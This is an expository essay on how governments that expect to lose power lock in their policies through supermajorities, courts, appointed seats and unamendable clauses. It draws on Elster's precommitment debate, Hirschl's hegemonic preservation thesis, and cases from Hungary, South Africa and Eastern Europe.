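# How Outgoing Elites Entrench Their Interests Through Constitutional Design

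## Constitutions, locks and rulers who expect to lose power

Constitutional entrenchment means writing rules so that later governments will find them hard to change. Governments do this for many reasons, one of which is that they expect to lose power. Such a government usually still controls its country's rule-making for some months or years, and it can use that time to make its policies, its appointees or its own legal protection hard for the next government to change or remove.

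Albertus and Menaldo (2018), in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, describe how South Africa's apartheid government negotiated its own exit in the early 1990s. Its party kept a place in the cabinet for the first five years of democracy, despite little popular support. A clause also protected soldiers, police and civil servants, most of them white, from replacement.

In this report, an outgoing elite is a group that still makes the rules but expects to lose control of government. It may be an army, a ruling party or a landowning class that sees its tenants gaining the vote. Such groups seldom say that they are protecting themselves. They tend to describe the rules they write as limits that a society is wisely placing on itself, and sometimes that description is fair.

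### What sets a constitution apart from ordinary law

According to the social theorist Jon Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, a law may count as constitutional because the country calls it "the constitution", because it regulates fundamental matters such as the powers of parliament, or because it is harder to amend than ordinary legislation. A law can meet some of these criteria but not others. New Zealand has a body of law that bears the name and covers the fundamental matters, yet parliament can change it by ordinary legislation. Israel has no document with that name, but it has a series of basic laws on subjects like the government and the judiciary, most of which bar changes during a state of emergency. Amending the basic law on the Israeli parliament also requires an absolute majority, which means more than half of all members, not just of those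 present.

Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than an ordinary law. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, notes that democratic theory conventionally defines a constitution by this feature, as a "higher law" beyond the reach of normal lawmaking. It is also the feature that matters most to a ruler who expects to lose power, because a new majority can repeal an ordinary law it dislikes, even one that is called a constitution or covers a fundamental subject.

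Entrenchment can also exist outside the constitution. Some countries have "organic laws", which are not part of the constitution but need more than an ordinary vote to change. When Elster wrote, France required an absolute majority for them and Hungary two thirds. Some important rules were missing from constitutions. The French and Hungarian constitutions did not specify how to elect parliament, though Hungary's electoral law was an organic one, and Elster knew of no constitution that secured the independence of state-owned media.

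### The main kinds of lock

A lock is any device that entrenches a rule or gives a minority a veto. Albertus and Menaldo catalogue the ones that authoritarian governments have most often left behind, and Elster's examples from Eastern Europe add a few more. The main kinds are these:

- A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, such as three fifths or two thirds. It hands a veto to any minority large enough to keep the other side below that share.
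- Appointed seats go to people whom the voters did not choose and cannot remove. Myanmar's army reserved 25 per cent of parliament for itself before it lost the elections of November 2015, and that was exactly the share it needed to block constitutional reform.
- Electoral rules turn votes into seats. A party that fears a rout may want proportional representation, which keeps seats in line with votes, while a party with rural support may give thinly populated districts more seats than their population warrants.
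- Courts with judicial review, the power to strike down laws that conflict with the constitution, can cancel what a new majority enacts. Judges whom the old government chose may still be sitting years after it has gone.
- Autonomous agencies take a decision out of the government's hands. The Czech constitution of 1992, for instance, forbids the government to give instructions to the central bank.
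- Immunities shield former rulers from prosecution, often through a ban on retroactive punishment. The Czech deputies who wrote the 1992 constitution required parliament's consent before anyone could prosecute a deputy for any offence at all, which, as Elster remarks, rid them of traffic penalties.
- Unamendable clauses rule out amendment altogether. No majority can lawfully change them, however large, so a successor must live with the clause or replace the whole constitution.

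Rulers can combine these devices, as Chile's military government did in its constitution of 1980. But a lock in a constitution is weak evidence of who put it there and why. Albertus and Menaldo themselves point out that the United States, which wrote its own constitution, has an indirectly elected president and a Senate in which ordinary bills often need a supermajority. Most of these devices can protect a vulnerable minority as well as a retired dictator, and telling the two apart requires knowing what the people who wrote the rule expected to happen next.

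### Why the expectation of losing matters

In a hypothetical legislature of 100 seats, the Blue Party holds 55 and the Green Party 45. Ordinary laws need 51 votes. The Blues have just passed a low flat tax, and they are also writing a new constitution, which they can adopt by simple majority. They can leave the tax as an ordinary law or put it in the constitution, where changing it would require 67 votes.

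Suppose first that the Blues stay in office. A recession comes and they want to raise the tax. Under the two-thirds rule they need 12 Green votes, and the Greens will want something in return. The lock has left the Blues with less freedom and no benefit, because nobody else could have changed the tax while they held a majority.

Now suppose the Blues lose, and the next legislature has 60 Greens and 40 Blues. The Greens could easily repeal the tax without the lock, but with it they are seven votes short. The Blues could block repeal with as few as 34 seats, since the other 66 would not be enough.

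Suppose, for illustration, that keeping the tax through a term in opposition is worth 10 points to the Blues, and that the loss of freedom during a term in government reduces their payoff by 4. If their chance of losing power is *q*, the lock is worth 10*q* − 4(1 − *q*) to them, which is positive once *q* exceeds 4/14, or about 29 per cent. They would lose 4 points if they were certain to stay in power and gain 10 if they were certain to leave.

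Two variations of this example are relevant to real cases. If the Blues can fill 10 of the 100 seats with their own long-term appointees, they need only 24 of the 90 elected seats to reach 34, so a party with little more than a quarter of the elected members can block everyone else. If the Blues start with 70 seats instead of 55, the two-thirds rule does not constrain them while they keep those seats, so even a small chance of losing some day is reason enough to adopt it.

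Some evidence supports the other half of the argument, that bodies which expect to stay in power avoid limiting themselves. The East European parliaments that wrote constitutions after 1989 were also ordinary legislatures and intended to remain so. Elster predicted that they would keep the power to amend the constitution for themselves, without requiring a referendum or a second vote by the next parliament, and he found this everywhere except in Romania. But this evidence covers only a handful of countries, and the same reasoning led him to expect weak constitutional courts, when most of the region got strong ones.

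The example also leaves out how a lock can fail. The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (2025), defines the "core" of a constitution as the provisions that nobody can amend, given the rules and the actors' preferences. On this view, a two-thirds requirement locks a rule only as long as no two-thirds majority wants to change it. In the imaginary legislature, the lock depends on the Blues keeping their 34 seats.

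### Hungary's two-thirds laws

After communist rule ended, Hungary required a two-thirds vote for constitutional amendments and for its "cardinal laws", the Hungarian version of organic laws. Dunay, in an account of the country's first 22 years of democracy, explains that nobody expected one party to hold two thirds of the seats alone, so the rule was supposed to make the main parties compromise. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a majority of that size. The rule no longer restrained the government, but it would still bind any later government with a smaller majority.

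Two years later Bánkuti and colleagues, in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, judged that Fidesz had given itself the greatest possible freedom while also entrenching itself, partly by placing loyalists in long-term posts with a veto over future governments. Fidesz passed several hundred cardinal laws. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, describes many of them as random policy preferences that Fidesz cemented on the assumption that a successor with a simple majority could not remove them. In *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments"), the journalist Molnár (2026) lists subjects the laws covered, including the trade in farmland and the use of the national coat of arms.

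Fidesz had just won by a landslide in 2010, so it was hardly an outgoing elite. Like the Blues with 70 seats, it could add locks without giving anything up. It began to expect defeat later. Szikszai reports in *Orbán prepares for difficult elections by changing the constitution (once again)* that the party amended the constitution again ahead of the 2026 elections, in ways that would limit what the next government could do, including its ability to rewrite existing laws under emergency powers.

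Fidesz lost the April 2026 election, and its locks failed because the electoral system that had strengthened it in office left it with too few seats in opposition to use the two-thirds rule. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski 2026) reports that Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, took 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats, while Fidesz took 38 per cent of the vote and 26 per cent of the seats. The system greatly magnifies the winner's lead, and four years earlier it had turned 54 per cent of the vote into 67.8 per cent of the seats for Fidesz. Under strict proportionality, Fidesz would have held more than a third of parliament in 2026, enough to defend every cardinal law it had passed.

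Gizińska's *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* recounts how the new majority amended the constitution on 13 July 2026. The amendment cut the number of subjects that require a two-thirds majority. Molnár quotes the government's reason, which was that cardinal laws needlessly restricted any democratic majority too small to amend the constitution. The government proposed to keep the two-thirds rule for matters it considered essential to a stable democracy, such as voting rights and the Constitutional Court. The package also removed the veto of the Budget Council, an autonomous agency. According to bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era*, the government argued that Fidesz appointees on the council could have blocked the annual budget and so brought on new elections. Tisza still entrenches rules of its own, however.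 In June it wrote a retroactive eight-year limit on prime ministers into the constitution, which keeps Orbán from returning to the post.

Most successors lack the votes to amend the constitution, though some could in principle ignore the old rules. Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why they usually do not. People who dislike a constitution may disagree about what should replace it. A government that breaks one inherited rule invites doubts about its other laws, including the ones it depends on. And where the old rulers still have friends in the army, an open breach of the constitution can be the signal for a coup.

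### Ulysses and the mast

The best-known defence of constitutional limits draws on a story in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders not to release him however much he begs. He begs when he hears the song, but the crew keep rowing.

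Philosophers call this precommitment, which means deliberately limiting one's own later choices. According to Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), people do it to protect themselves against passion or a change in their preferences, by removing an option, making it more burdensome or delaying it. One example is giving a friend the car keys before a party.

Many writers have compared a people adopting a constitution to Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and refuse his later orders to free him. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) traces the comparison back to the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who wrote that the kings of Persia could not repeal laws once they had established them. In Spinoza's view, a minister who refused an order against those laws was still obeying the king, because he was carrying out the king's permanent will, just as the crew carried out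 Ulysses' first order by refusing his later ones. In 1871 the American politician John Potter Stockton called constitutions "chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". Another version describes a constitution as rules that Peter makes when sober for Peter when drunk.

The comparison is attractive because it answers the complaint that constitutional rules frustrate today's majority. If the people bound themselves, those rules are still an exercise of their own will. Elster did more than anyone to popularise the idea, though he later came to doubt it and was already raising difficulties in his 1995 essay. Countries tend to write constitutions during crises, when people are not especially level-headed. The drafters may also share the prejudices that a constitution ought to restrain. In Bulgaria in 1990 and 1991, ethnic Bulgarians controlled the drafting and adopted some of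 the most illiberal provisions in the region, at the expense of the Turkish-speaking minority.

Elster observes that groups pursuing their own interest nearly always appeal to the common good. Small parties, for example, defend proportional representation on grounds of democracy, while large parties defend majority voting on grounds of stability. This does not mean that every such argument is insincere. In Czechoslovakia after 1989, Václav Havel's movement could have swept the first free election under majority voting, but it limited its own power by choosing a proportional system because it wanted all political tendencies in parliament, including the Communists.

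In Homer's story, Ulysses orders his men to tie him up and is glad of it afterwards. In the 100-seat legislature, the Blues impose the constraint on the Greens, and nobody has asked the Greens whether they approve. Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, suggests that a legislature that writes a constitution may be binding itself, or may be using the constitution to bind others and so enlarge its own freedom of action. Each lock therefore has to be examined to see who is binding whom.

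## When binding oneself is really binding others

Elster was once more willing to believe that a people can bind itself. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he suggested that periodic elections might be "the electorate's method of binding itself" against its own impulsiveness. Voters who could recall their representatives at any moment would change policy abruptly and often, whereas a fixed term gives a government time to carry out a plan. He offered independent central banks as another example.

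The book was mainly about individuals, and it set five strict conditions for self-binding, which Rothwell (2025) reviews in *Ulysses Rebound*. A person must make one decision now in order to make another more likely later. The earlier act must do more than add new options. It must start some process in the outside world, so a silent resolution to stop smoking does not count. It must be easier to carry out than the later decision would have been without it. It must also be deliberate, so a smoker binds himself by throwing away his cigarettes but not by forgetting them at home. All five conditions presuppose that the person who makes the first decision will also face the second.

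Constitutions often fail on that point. In *Ulises revisitado*, a later essay he described as partly self-criticism, Elster wrote that he had taken the idea of constitutional self-binding too seriously. He credited a remark by his friend and mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster thought this extreme, but probably nearer the truth than the view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. Rothwell attributes his change of mind to objections from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron and others, which may have played a part, though Elster names Seip.

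By the time of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster had withdrawn his claim about elections: "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He reasoned that voters' inability to dismiss their representatives at will probably had more to do with what politicians wanted than with what voters wanted. He had confused the effect of a rule with the reason for it. Fixed terms may make government steadier, but that does not show that anyone introduced them for this purpose, let alone that the voters did.

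Elster also came to think that comparing a society to a person was misleading. A person may be torn between two wishes, but some part of him plans for the long term and can restrain the rest. Society, Elster wrote, has "neither an ego nor an id". No group in it has a built-in right to speak for everyone's long-term interest, and he considered most claims to do so opportunistic and hypocritical. Krzysztof Pelc, a scholar of international relations whose 2026 essay *Ulysses Unbound* shares its title with Elster's book, likes to ask his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The shipmates get both orders, to tie him up and to release him, from the same man, who warned them beforehand, whereas in a country the people who impose a constraint are usually not the people who want to remove it.

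### Whom the rules bind

Elster's plainest example comes from the French Revolution. In July 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he ordered a regiment to march on Paris. These moves provoked the uprisings of 14 July and of 5 and 6 October, and the assembly prevailed. Remembering the danger, it wrote a rule into the constitution of September 1791 that forbade the king to bring any regiment within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its request or permission. The king had no say in this rule, because the veto the constitution gave him did not extend to the constitution itself. The rule bound him but not the legislature, which could still call in troops whenever it liked.

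In Elster's next example, a constituent assembly votes by simple majority to protect certain property rights, and adds that the next legislature may change them only by a two-thirds vote. The two-thirds rule binds the next legislature, although it looks more like self-restraint than the previous example did.

But an assembly is not one person. Suppose that 51 of its 100 delegates vote for the clause and 49 vote against it. The abbé Sieyès, a leading theorist of the Revolution, held that once a majority has spoken, its opinion becomes the general will. The French assembly took this so seriously that it kept no record of how many members had voted on each side. In Elster's view, however, the 51 have simply bound the 49, who could repeal an ordinary law by winning over two colleagues but need 18 under the two-thirds rule.

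The 51 may also be acting strategically. Elster imagines that they favour property but fear that this will soon be the minority view in the country. Their opponents could repeal an ordinary law as soon as the 51 lost two seats. The 67 per cent threshold lets the 51 block repeal from opposition, like the Blues with their flat tax, although they never had 67 votes themselves. The rule binds the majority they expect to follow them, without stopping the 51 from doing anything they wanted to do.

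When suffrage is restricted, a majority of the delegates may represent a minority of the population. Framers who expect the vote to spread can protect property before the new voters arrive. Thornton Anderson, whom Elster cites, read the American constitution this way. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, James Madison warned that population growth would swell the number of poor people who "secretly sigh for a more equal distribution" of life's blessings. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) quotes the speech as evidence that Madison wanted the Senate partly as a guard against the poor. Such protections bind future voters who had no vote when the framers wrote them. Many of the American framers saw themselves as protecting the majority from its own passions. Elster replies that even if they were sincere, a minority was restraining a majority, which is not self-restraint.

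### Majorities that did bind themselves

But Seip's "never" is too strong, and Elster gives counterexamples from Eastern Europe. Hungary's constituent assembly of 1989–90 created a powerful constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. Elster calls this an explicit act of self-limitation. Romania's assembly, by contrast, made it possible in 1991 to override its court's decisions.

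His other counterexample is the Czech rule that bans the government from instructing the central bank. As with the French troop rule, a parliament was restraining an executive, but the Czech government comes from the parliamentary majority, so the deputies who voted for the rule were restraining their own side.

Economists have an explanation for why a government might want an independent central bank. If a government promises zero inflation, and unions and employers believe it and agree on wages accordingly, it can then expand the money supply and let prices rise. Real wages fall, so firms hire more people. But unions and employers who expect this will agree on higher wages in advance, and prices will rise without creating extra jobs. Even a government that cares only about the public interest may be unable to make anyone believe its promise. Handing monetary policy to a bank that it cannot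 instruct solves this problem, and the government benefits while it is still in office.

### Why a society can always untie itself

Even these majorities did not bind themselves as firmly as Ulysses did. Most constitutional rules make change difficult but not impossible, and people can always act outside the constitution. Someone who distrusts himself with an inheritance can put it into a certificate that he cannot cash for a year, because he does not control the bank. Elster argues that a society has nothing comparable outside itself. Membership of an international body with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund, comes closest, but it only raises the penalty for a breach.

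Sánchez-Cuenca agrees and adds that a rule holds only as long as people expect it to hold. For example, Article 79 of the German constitution forbids amending certain principles but does not forbid amending Article 79 itself. In principle, a parliament could amend Article 79 first and then the protected principles.

In Poland, a provision left over from communist times let parliament overturn the constitutional court's rulings against its laws. The constitution did not say how large a majority this required. An ordinary statute set it at two thirds, but parliament could change that statute by a simple majority, so Elster calls the two-thirds requirement essentially fictitious.

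In October 1992, while writing an interim constitution, the Sejm, Poland's lower house, changed its own rules of procedure in a way that constrained the Senate. Under the old rules, a Senate amendment passed unless two thirds of the Sejm rejected it. Under the new ones, a Senate amendment to a constitutional law failed unless two thirds accepted it. The deputies then voted down the Senate's amendments to the interim constitution.

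Dictators have the same problem in a worse form. When China opened up its agriculture in the 1980s, farmers did not know whether the government would let them keep their profits, and many spent them on luxuries rather than reinvesting them. The leaders may have wanted to promise not to interfere, but Elster argues that because they held all the power, they had no way to deprive themselves of it and nobody had reason to believe them. He concludes that effective precommitment may require a separation of powers, which a dictatorship lacks by definition. The political scientist Robert Barros, however, has argued that Chile's junta did bind itself.

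Making a constitution harder to change is not always the answer. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, came to think it safer to make orderly change easy. He compared the French to lunatics whom one should avoid tying up, in case the restraint enrages them.

### Reflexive and transitive commitments

Sánchez-Cuenca's terms for Elster's distinction are reflexive commitment, by which people commit themselves, and transitive commitment, by which they commit somebody else. He writes that a purely transitive commitment is the same as the sheer exercise of power.

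Many real cases involve binding both oneself and others. The conquistador Hernán Cortés sank his boats in Mexico to convince his men that they could not retreat. He wanted to fight anyway, so the measure was aimed at them. But he also gave up his own escape route, which he would have wanted if the campaign had gone badly.

Two imaginary governments show how the mixture can vary. One has fanatical religious views and bans shops from opening on Sundays. It puts the ban in the constitution so that repeal would take a two-thirds vote and a referendum. The other amends the constitution to forbid itself to subsidise state-owned companies. It had often threatened to stop covering their losses, but the companies did not believe it, so they had little reason to cut costs.

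Each government has committed itself to a rule that it cannot now easily repeal. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes this from being constrained by the rule's content. The subsidy rule stops the government from doing something it would be under pressure to do next year. The Sunday rule constrains shopkeepers, and later governments that might want to let them open. Its makers can truthfully say that they have bound themselves, because they can no longer repeal the ban at will, but they never wanted to repeal it.

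The two governments did have to get their amendments through. Sánchez-Cuenca notes that the obstacles to repealing a rule usually make it hard to adopt as well, while a rule that passes easily is just as easy to repeal. In 1985 the United States Congress passed a law that was supposed to balance the budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. Congress exempted some important programmes, revised the schedule in 1987 and repealed the law in 1990, and the deficit in 1991 was 265 billion dollars.

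Constitution-makers can get around this difficulty when they can adopt the text by simple majority and require a supermajority for amendments. The wider the gap between the two thresholds, the easier it is for them to entrench a provision and the harder it is for anyone to remove it later. A crisis can have a similar effect even if the thresholds are equal, because an assembly may reach a two-thirds majority in the months after a war or a dictatorship and never reach one again.

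### Three questions to ask of a lock

The difference between the Sunday ban and the subsidy rule can be quantified using the 100-seat legislature from the previous section. In that example, keeping a policy alive through a term in opposition was worth 10 points to the Blues, and *q* was their chance of losing power. If *b* is the lock's value to them during a term in government, its expected value is 10*q* + *b*(1 − *q*).

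For the flat tax, *b* was −4. For a Sunday ban that the Blues would never want to lift, *b* is 0. For a subsidy rule that spares them bailouts they could not otherwise refuse, *b* might be 3. If the Blues are certain to stay in power, *q* is 0 and the three locks are worth −4, 0 and 3, so only the subsidy rule is worth having. If they are certain to leave, *q* is 1 and each lock is worth 10, whatever *b* is. An outgoing elite's talk of self-restraint is hard to take at face value because the lock would restrain that elite for almost no time before it leaves office.

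Three questions follow for any lock:

- *Does the rule forbid something its makers would otherwise do?* If they have never wanted to do it and are unlikely to start, the rule is aimed at somebody else. What they did before the rule existed is usually better evidence than what they said when they proposed it.
- *Does it bite while they hold power?* A rule that takes effect on the day its makers leave cannot restrain them, even if it forbids something they did regularly. The same is true of a supermajority requirement while they have the votes to meet it.
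- *Who can release the bond?* If the makers can lift the rule alone, it hardly restrains them. If their successors need the consent of the makers' party or appointees, the makers have kept a veto over what happens after they have gone.

The examples so far give these answers:

| Rule | Forbids what its makers would do? | Bites while they hold power? | Who can release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the king's troops, 1791 | No | On the king only | The legislature, by giving permission |
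| Property clause (51% to adopt, 67% to repeal) | No | Hardly | Two thirds of a later legislature |
| Sunday closing | No | Not on them | Two thirds and a referendum |
| Ban on subsidies | Yes | Yes | Two thirds and a referendum |
| Hungary's constitutional court | Yes, if they expect to go on legislating | Yes, on the same condition | Two thirds of parliament |
| Czech central bank | Yes, if they would be tempted to inflate | Yes | Three fifths of parliament |

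A rule can come to bind different people over time, even if its wording stays the same. After a government that banned subsidies leaves office, the ban may bind a successor that believes in state industry and campaigned on supporting it.

These questions also do not settle whether a rule is good. After the Second World War, the occupying powers pressed West Germany to adopt a decentralised constitution to prevent a return of German nationalism. They were plainly binding others, but few people now criticise them for it. Pressure from the Council of Europe is largely why the Bulgarian constitution of 1991 protects minorities at all.

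Rothwell goes further, arguing that rules can commit people who never chose them, so a constitution may be a real commitment for a generation that had no part in it. That may be right about what "commitment" means, but it does not help identify who gains from the rule. Whether a majority may rightly bind its successors is a separate dispute. Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) defends constitutional limits, Waldron attacks the argument from precommitment, and Kis's *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) returns to the question.

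### Cases the questions leave undecided

The American campaign for a balanced-budget amendment is hard to classify because its supporters may want different things. Elster suspects that the main argument for it is that Congress cannot otherwise resist all the groups that lobby for spending. He adds that legislators may also resemble people who sincerely intend to save but keep putting it off until next year. In both cases, they would be restraining themselves. Sánchez-Cuenca sees the amendment as an attempt by opponents of almost any economic role for the state to constrain people who think deficits can be harmless or useful. The same text would serve both purposes, and one legislator could have both in mind. Supporters' voting records would help distinguish the two, since legislators who regularly vote for deficits have behavior of their own to restrain.

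Parties can also propose constitutional constraints for other reasons. A Norwegian party once proposed that the constitution reserve oil revenue above a certain level for future pensions. The party spoke of the welfare of later generations, but Elster thought it was more interested in winning older people's votes.

Hungary's constitutional court is a less certain example of self-binding than Elster suggests. The parliament that passed the court's founding law in October 1989 dated from communist rule, and free elections were only months away. Deputies who expected to keep their seats were limiting their own future laws, but those who expected to lose were limiting their successors' laws, and may have been glad to. Because the law was the same in either case, we would need evidence of how the deputies rated their chances of re-election to know whom they meant to bind.

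Sánchez-Cuenca compares the rules that set up the political game to the rules of chess, which do not restrict the players in any ordinary sense, because without them there would be no game. He therefore doubts that choosing between a presidential and a parliamentary system commits anyone to anything. But he points out that constitutional rules, unlike those of chess, affect who gets what, and that a framer may favour a presidency because he hopes to be president. An electoral system does not forbid any party to do anything, so asking what it forbids reveals no problem, even if it gives its makers' party enough seats to block every reform. To judge such a rule, one has to work out how many seats each party would have won under the alternatives its makers rejected.

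## Hirschl's thesis that threatened elites empower courts

In 1942 only the United States and Norway had a court that could strike down laws passed by the national legislature. Sixty years later more than eighty countries had one, according to Goldstein's review essay *From Democracy to Juristocracy* (2004). In most of them, politicians created this power by voting for a constitution or bill of rights that let judges overrule them.

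It is not obvious why a party that controls the legislature would empower courts. It can pass whatever laws it likes, and judicial review lets judges it cannot dismiss strike them down. Courts have no army or budget to force legislatures to accept review, so legislatures can easily refuse it, and for most of the twentieth century most did.

The political scientist Ran Hirschl argues that when groups that have long dominated a country's politics see their hold on elected bodies slipping, they move decisions to courts that they expect to share their preferences. He calls this hegemonic preservation, and presents it in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* (2004) and in a book of the same year, *Towards Juristocracy*.

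### The argument step by step

Hirschl assumes that judicial power grows out of a country's political struggles and can't be understood apart from them. It follows that historians should explain why rulers refused a bill of rights for years as well as why they eventually accepted one. He also assumes that every institution favours some groups over others, and that powerful people tend to support the institutions that favour them.

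Politicians who hand authority to judges seem to act against their own interests. Hirschl therefore concludes that, unless proven otherwise, politicians who introduce judicial review, or who could block it but don't, expect to gain from it. They accept limits on themselves because they think the same limits will hurt their rivals more.

Politicians can gain from empowering courts in several ways. They can leave judges to decide questions on which any position would lose a politician votes, such as abortion in the United States or who counts as a Jew in Israel. They can use a court's reputation for impartiality to win support for a contentious policy. If they expect to lose control of the legislature, they can rely on judges to protect their policies, which is the motive that matters most for an outgoing elite.

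Hirschl's argument depends heavily on the presumption that politicians who vote for a bill of rights do so out of calculation unless someone proves otherwise. A politician who votes for one out of conviction looks much like one who does it out of calculation, so the thesis is most persuasive where politicians fought against such rights for years and changed their minds as their prospects got worse.

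### Who gains and who moves first

Politicians are one of three groups in Hirschl's account. Another is economic elites, by which he means large companies and industrialists. They gain because most bills of rights protect private life and private property from the state. A constitutional right to property or to practise a trade can help them fight regulation, trade barriers and collective bargaining. It can also reassure foreign investors, and international lenders sometimes ask for one.

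Judges gain influence at home and standing abroad. When South Africa's new Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty in 1995, it discussed rulings from ten other jurisdictions, including Botswana, Hungary and India, as well as decisions by the European Court of Human Rights and a United Nations committee. Law professors, human rights organisations and law firms also gain status and work. Hirschl observes that the legal profession has campaigned for judicial review almost everywhere.

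Judges nearly always want more influence, and business nearly always wants more protection for property, so these preferences cannot explain why a country adopts a bill of rights in one year and not another. The attitude of politicians, who have the most freedom to lose, does vary. Hirschl therefore treats their change of position as the trigger, and judges and business as allies whose cooperation they need.

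### When judges are a safe choice

A threatened elite cannot simply give power to any court. Hirschl lists three conditions in *Looking Sideways, Looking Backwards, Looking Forwards* (2000) that make the strategy likely:

- The public regards judges as professional, honest and politically impartial. Otherwise a ruling against the new majority would look like the old government's work, and might not survive.
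- The elite largely controls judicial appointments.
- The court's constitutional rulings predictably match the elite's values and policy preferences.

The last condition matters because the Blues in the imaginary legislature control their own 34 votes under the two-thirds rule, but they do not control the judges. Suppose the Blues rely on a court to protect their flat tax, and the court defends it against the Greens with probability *p*. If the other values stay the same, the arrangement is worth 10*pq* − 4(1 − *q*) to the Blues, where *q* is their chance of losing power. The Blues gain when *q* exceeds 4/(10*p* + 4). Their chance of defeat must exceed about 31 per cent if the judges side with them nine times in ten, and 80 per cent if the judges do so one time in ten.

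The conditions are in some tension, because judges whom one party has visibly picked are unlikely to keep a reputation for impartiality. The strategy works best where judges already come from the same schools, neighbourhoods and professions as the elite, so the elite does not have to pick them.

### Why then and not ten years earlier?

Hirschl objects to rival accounts mainly on timing. According to one such account, courts gain power as democracy spreads because a democracy needs them to settle disputes about the rules. That may fit Eastern Europe after 1989, but Canada, Israel and New Zealand had been democracies for decades when they adopted their bills of rights, and none was changing its form of government.

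Another explanation is that democracies learned from the Second World War that individuals need protection from majorities. In *Hegemonic Preservation in Action* (2004), a paper on the proposed constitution for the European Union, Hirschl asks why Canada drew this lesson in 1982, Israel in 1992 and South Africa between 1993 and 1996, rather than a decade or two earlier. He also doubts that a country's enthusiasm for judicial review is a good indicator of its respect for liberty. Norway and Sweden were lukewarm about the American model and the Netherlands long opposed it, yet their citizens were no less free than Americans.

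Hirschl makes the same complaint about precommitment, which he says does not explain why Canadians grew worried about their own impulses in 1982. He thinks it offers, at best, a justification after the fact. Elster made a similar point when he admitted that he had confused the effect of a rule with the reason for it.

The objection is strong against any constant cause, but it does not rule out causes that build up slowly. Support for a bill of rights may grow for thirty years while a few well-placed opponents block it, and then succeed when they leave office. The objection can also be raised against Hirschl's thesis. The Israeli Labor Party, which represented much of the country's old elite, lost its dominance in the late 1970s, so one might ask why its members waited until 1992.

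Some of Hirschl's shorter examples pass the test easily. For many years Britain would not write the European Convention on Human Rights into its own law, yet British officials enthusiastically put the same rights into the constitutions of African colonies approaching independence, including Nigeria in 1959 and Kenya in 1960, where white settlers and foreign investors had property to protect. Sánchez-Cuenca would call this an almost purely transitive commitment, since Britain accepted no comparable restraint at home.

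### How South Africa's National Party discovered rights

South Africa is the most detailed example in Hirschl's article. Paul Kruger, president of a Boer republic in the late nineteenth century, called courts' power to test legislation "a principle invented by the Devil". The National Party, which introduced apartheid after 1948, largely agreed. In the 1950s parliament barred the courts from inquiring into the validity of its laws. The 1961 constitution repeated the ban, with an exception for the clause guaranteeing the equality of English and Afrikaans.

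When the province of Natal asked for an entrenched bill of rights, Prime Minister Hendrik Verwoerd replied that nobody had shown how to guarantee rights without sacrificing the sovereignty of parliament. The 1983 constitution took the same position. Around 1984, party leaders were also still arguing publicly that a bill of rights would place the individual above the state and so go against Afrikaner political and religious traditions.

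In April 1986 the minister of justice, H.J. Coetsee, asked the South African Law Commission, an official body that advises on legal reform, to investigate "group and human rights". By then, Hirschl argues, it was becoming obvious that repression could not sustain apartheid. International isolation had also cut the country off from foreign capital, and its income from gold was declining. White business owners needed apartheid to end, but they feared what a black majority might do with their property.

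The commission published a working paper in March 1989 that recommended an entrenched bill of rights. In February 1990, the month he legalised the African National Congress (ANC), President F.W. de Klerk told parliament that a future constitution would have to include one. The commission followed with a draft charter in August 1991. The commission, which had no black members, warned of "the dictatorship of a democratic majority".

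The content of the National Party's demands is at least as revealing as their timing. The party published its own Charter of Fundamental Rights in February 1993, when it could expect to be a minority in the next parliament. The charter would have protected citizens against the state but not against each other. Its text gave the example that a dissatisfied employee could not use it to sue his employer. The black majority was about to take control of the state, while most large employers would stay in white hands. In the constitutional negotiations, the National Party and the smaller Democratic Party, both with substantial business backing, wanted the strongest possible property rights and the narrowest possible rights to strike, form unions and bargain collectively.

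The interim constitution of 1993 contained a bill of rights and provided for a Constitutional Court. Roelf Meyer, the government's chief negotiator, later said of the result, "We wanted individual rights and a Constitutional Court. So we got what we wanted."

The most telling of the three questions about a lock here is whether the rule constrains its makers while they hold power. South Africa's bill of rights forbade much of what the National Party had done for forty years, but it took effect on 27 April 1994, during the election that ended the party's control of government.

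### What the ANC wanted

All of this is strong evidence about the National Party's motives but weaker evidence about why South Africa has a bill of rights, because the party could not adopt a constitution alone. The ANC also agreed to a bill of rights, although it was about to win power and would be the first government bound by the new limits.

Hirschl explains the ANC's consent by the need to reassure investors and keep capital in the country. He contrasts this consent with the socialist programme of the Freedom Charter, which the ANC had championed throughout the apartheid years. His explanation may well account for the property clause, but it is less convincing for the rest of the bill of rights. The ANC had called for such a bill in its constitutional guidelines of 1988, before the Law Commission's working paper appeared, and its members had their own reasons to want one because the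 state had banned, detained and censored them.

An elected body also wrote the final text. Goldstein notes that the 1994 election produced a Constituent Assembly, which adopted the permanent constitution and bill of rights in 1996. The National Party's successors therefore had a say in these rules, unlike the successors of Chile's military government, which imposed its rules in 1980. But the final constitution had to respect principles that negotiators had agreed on in 1993, and the Constitutional Court refused to certify the assembly's first version in 1996.

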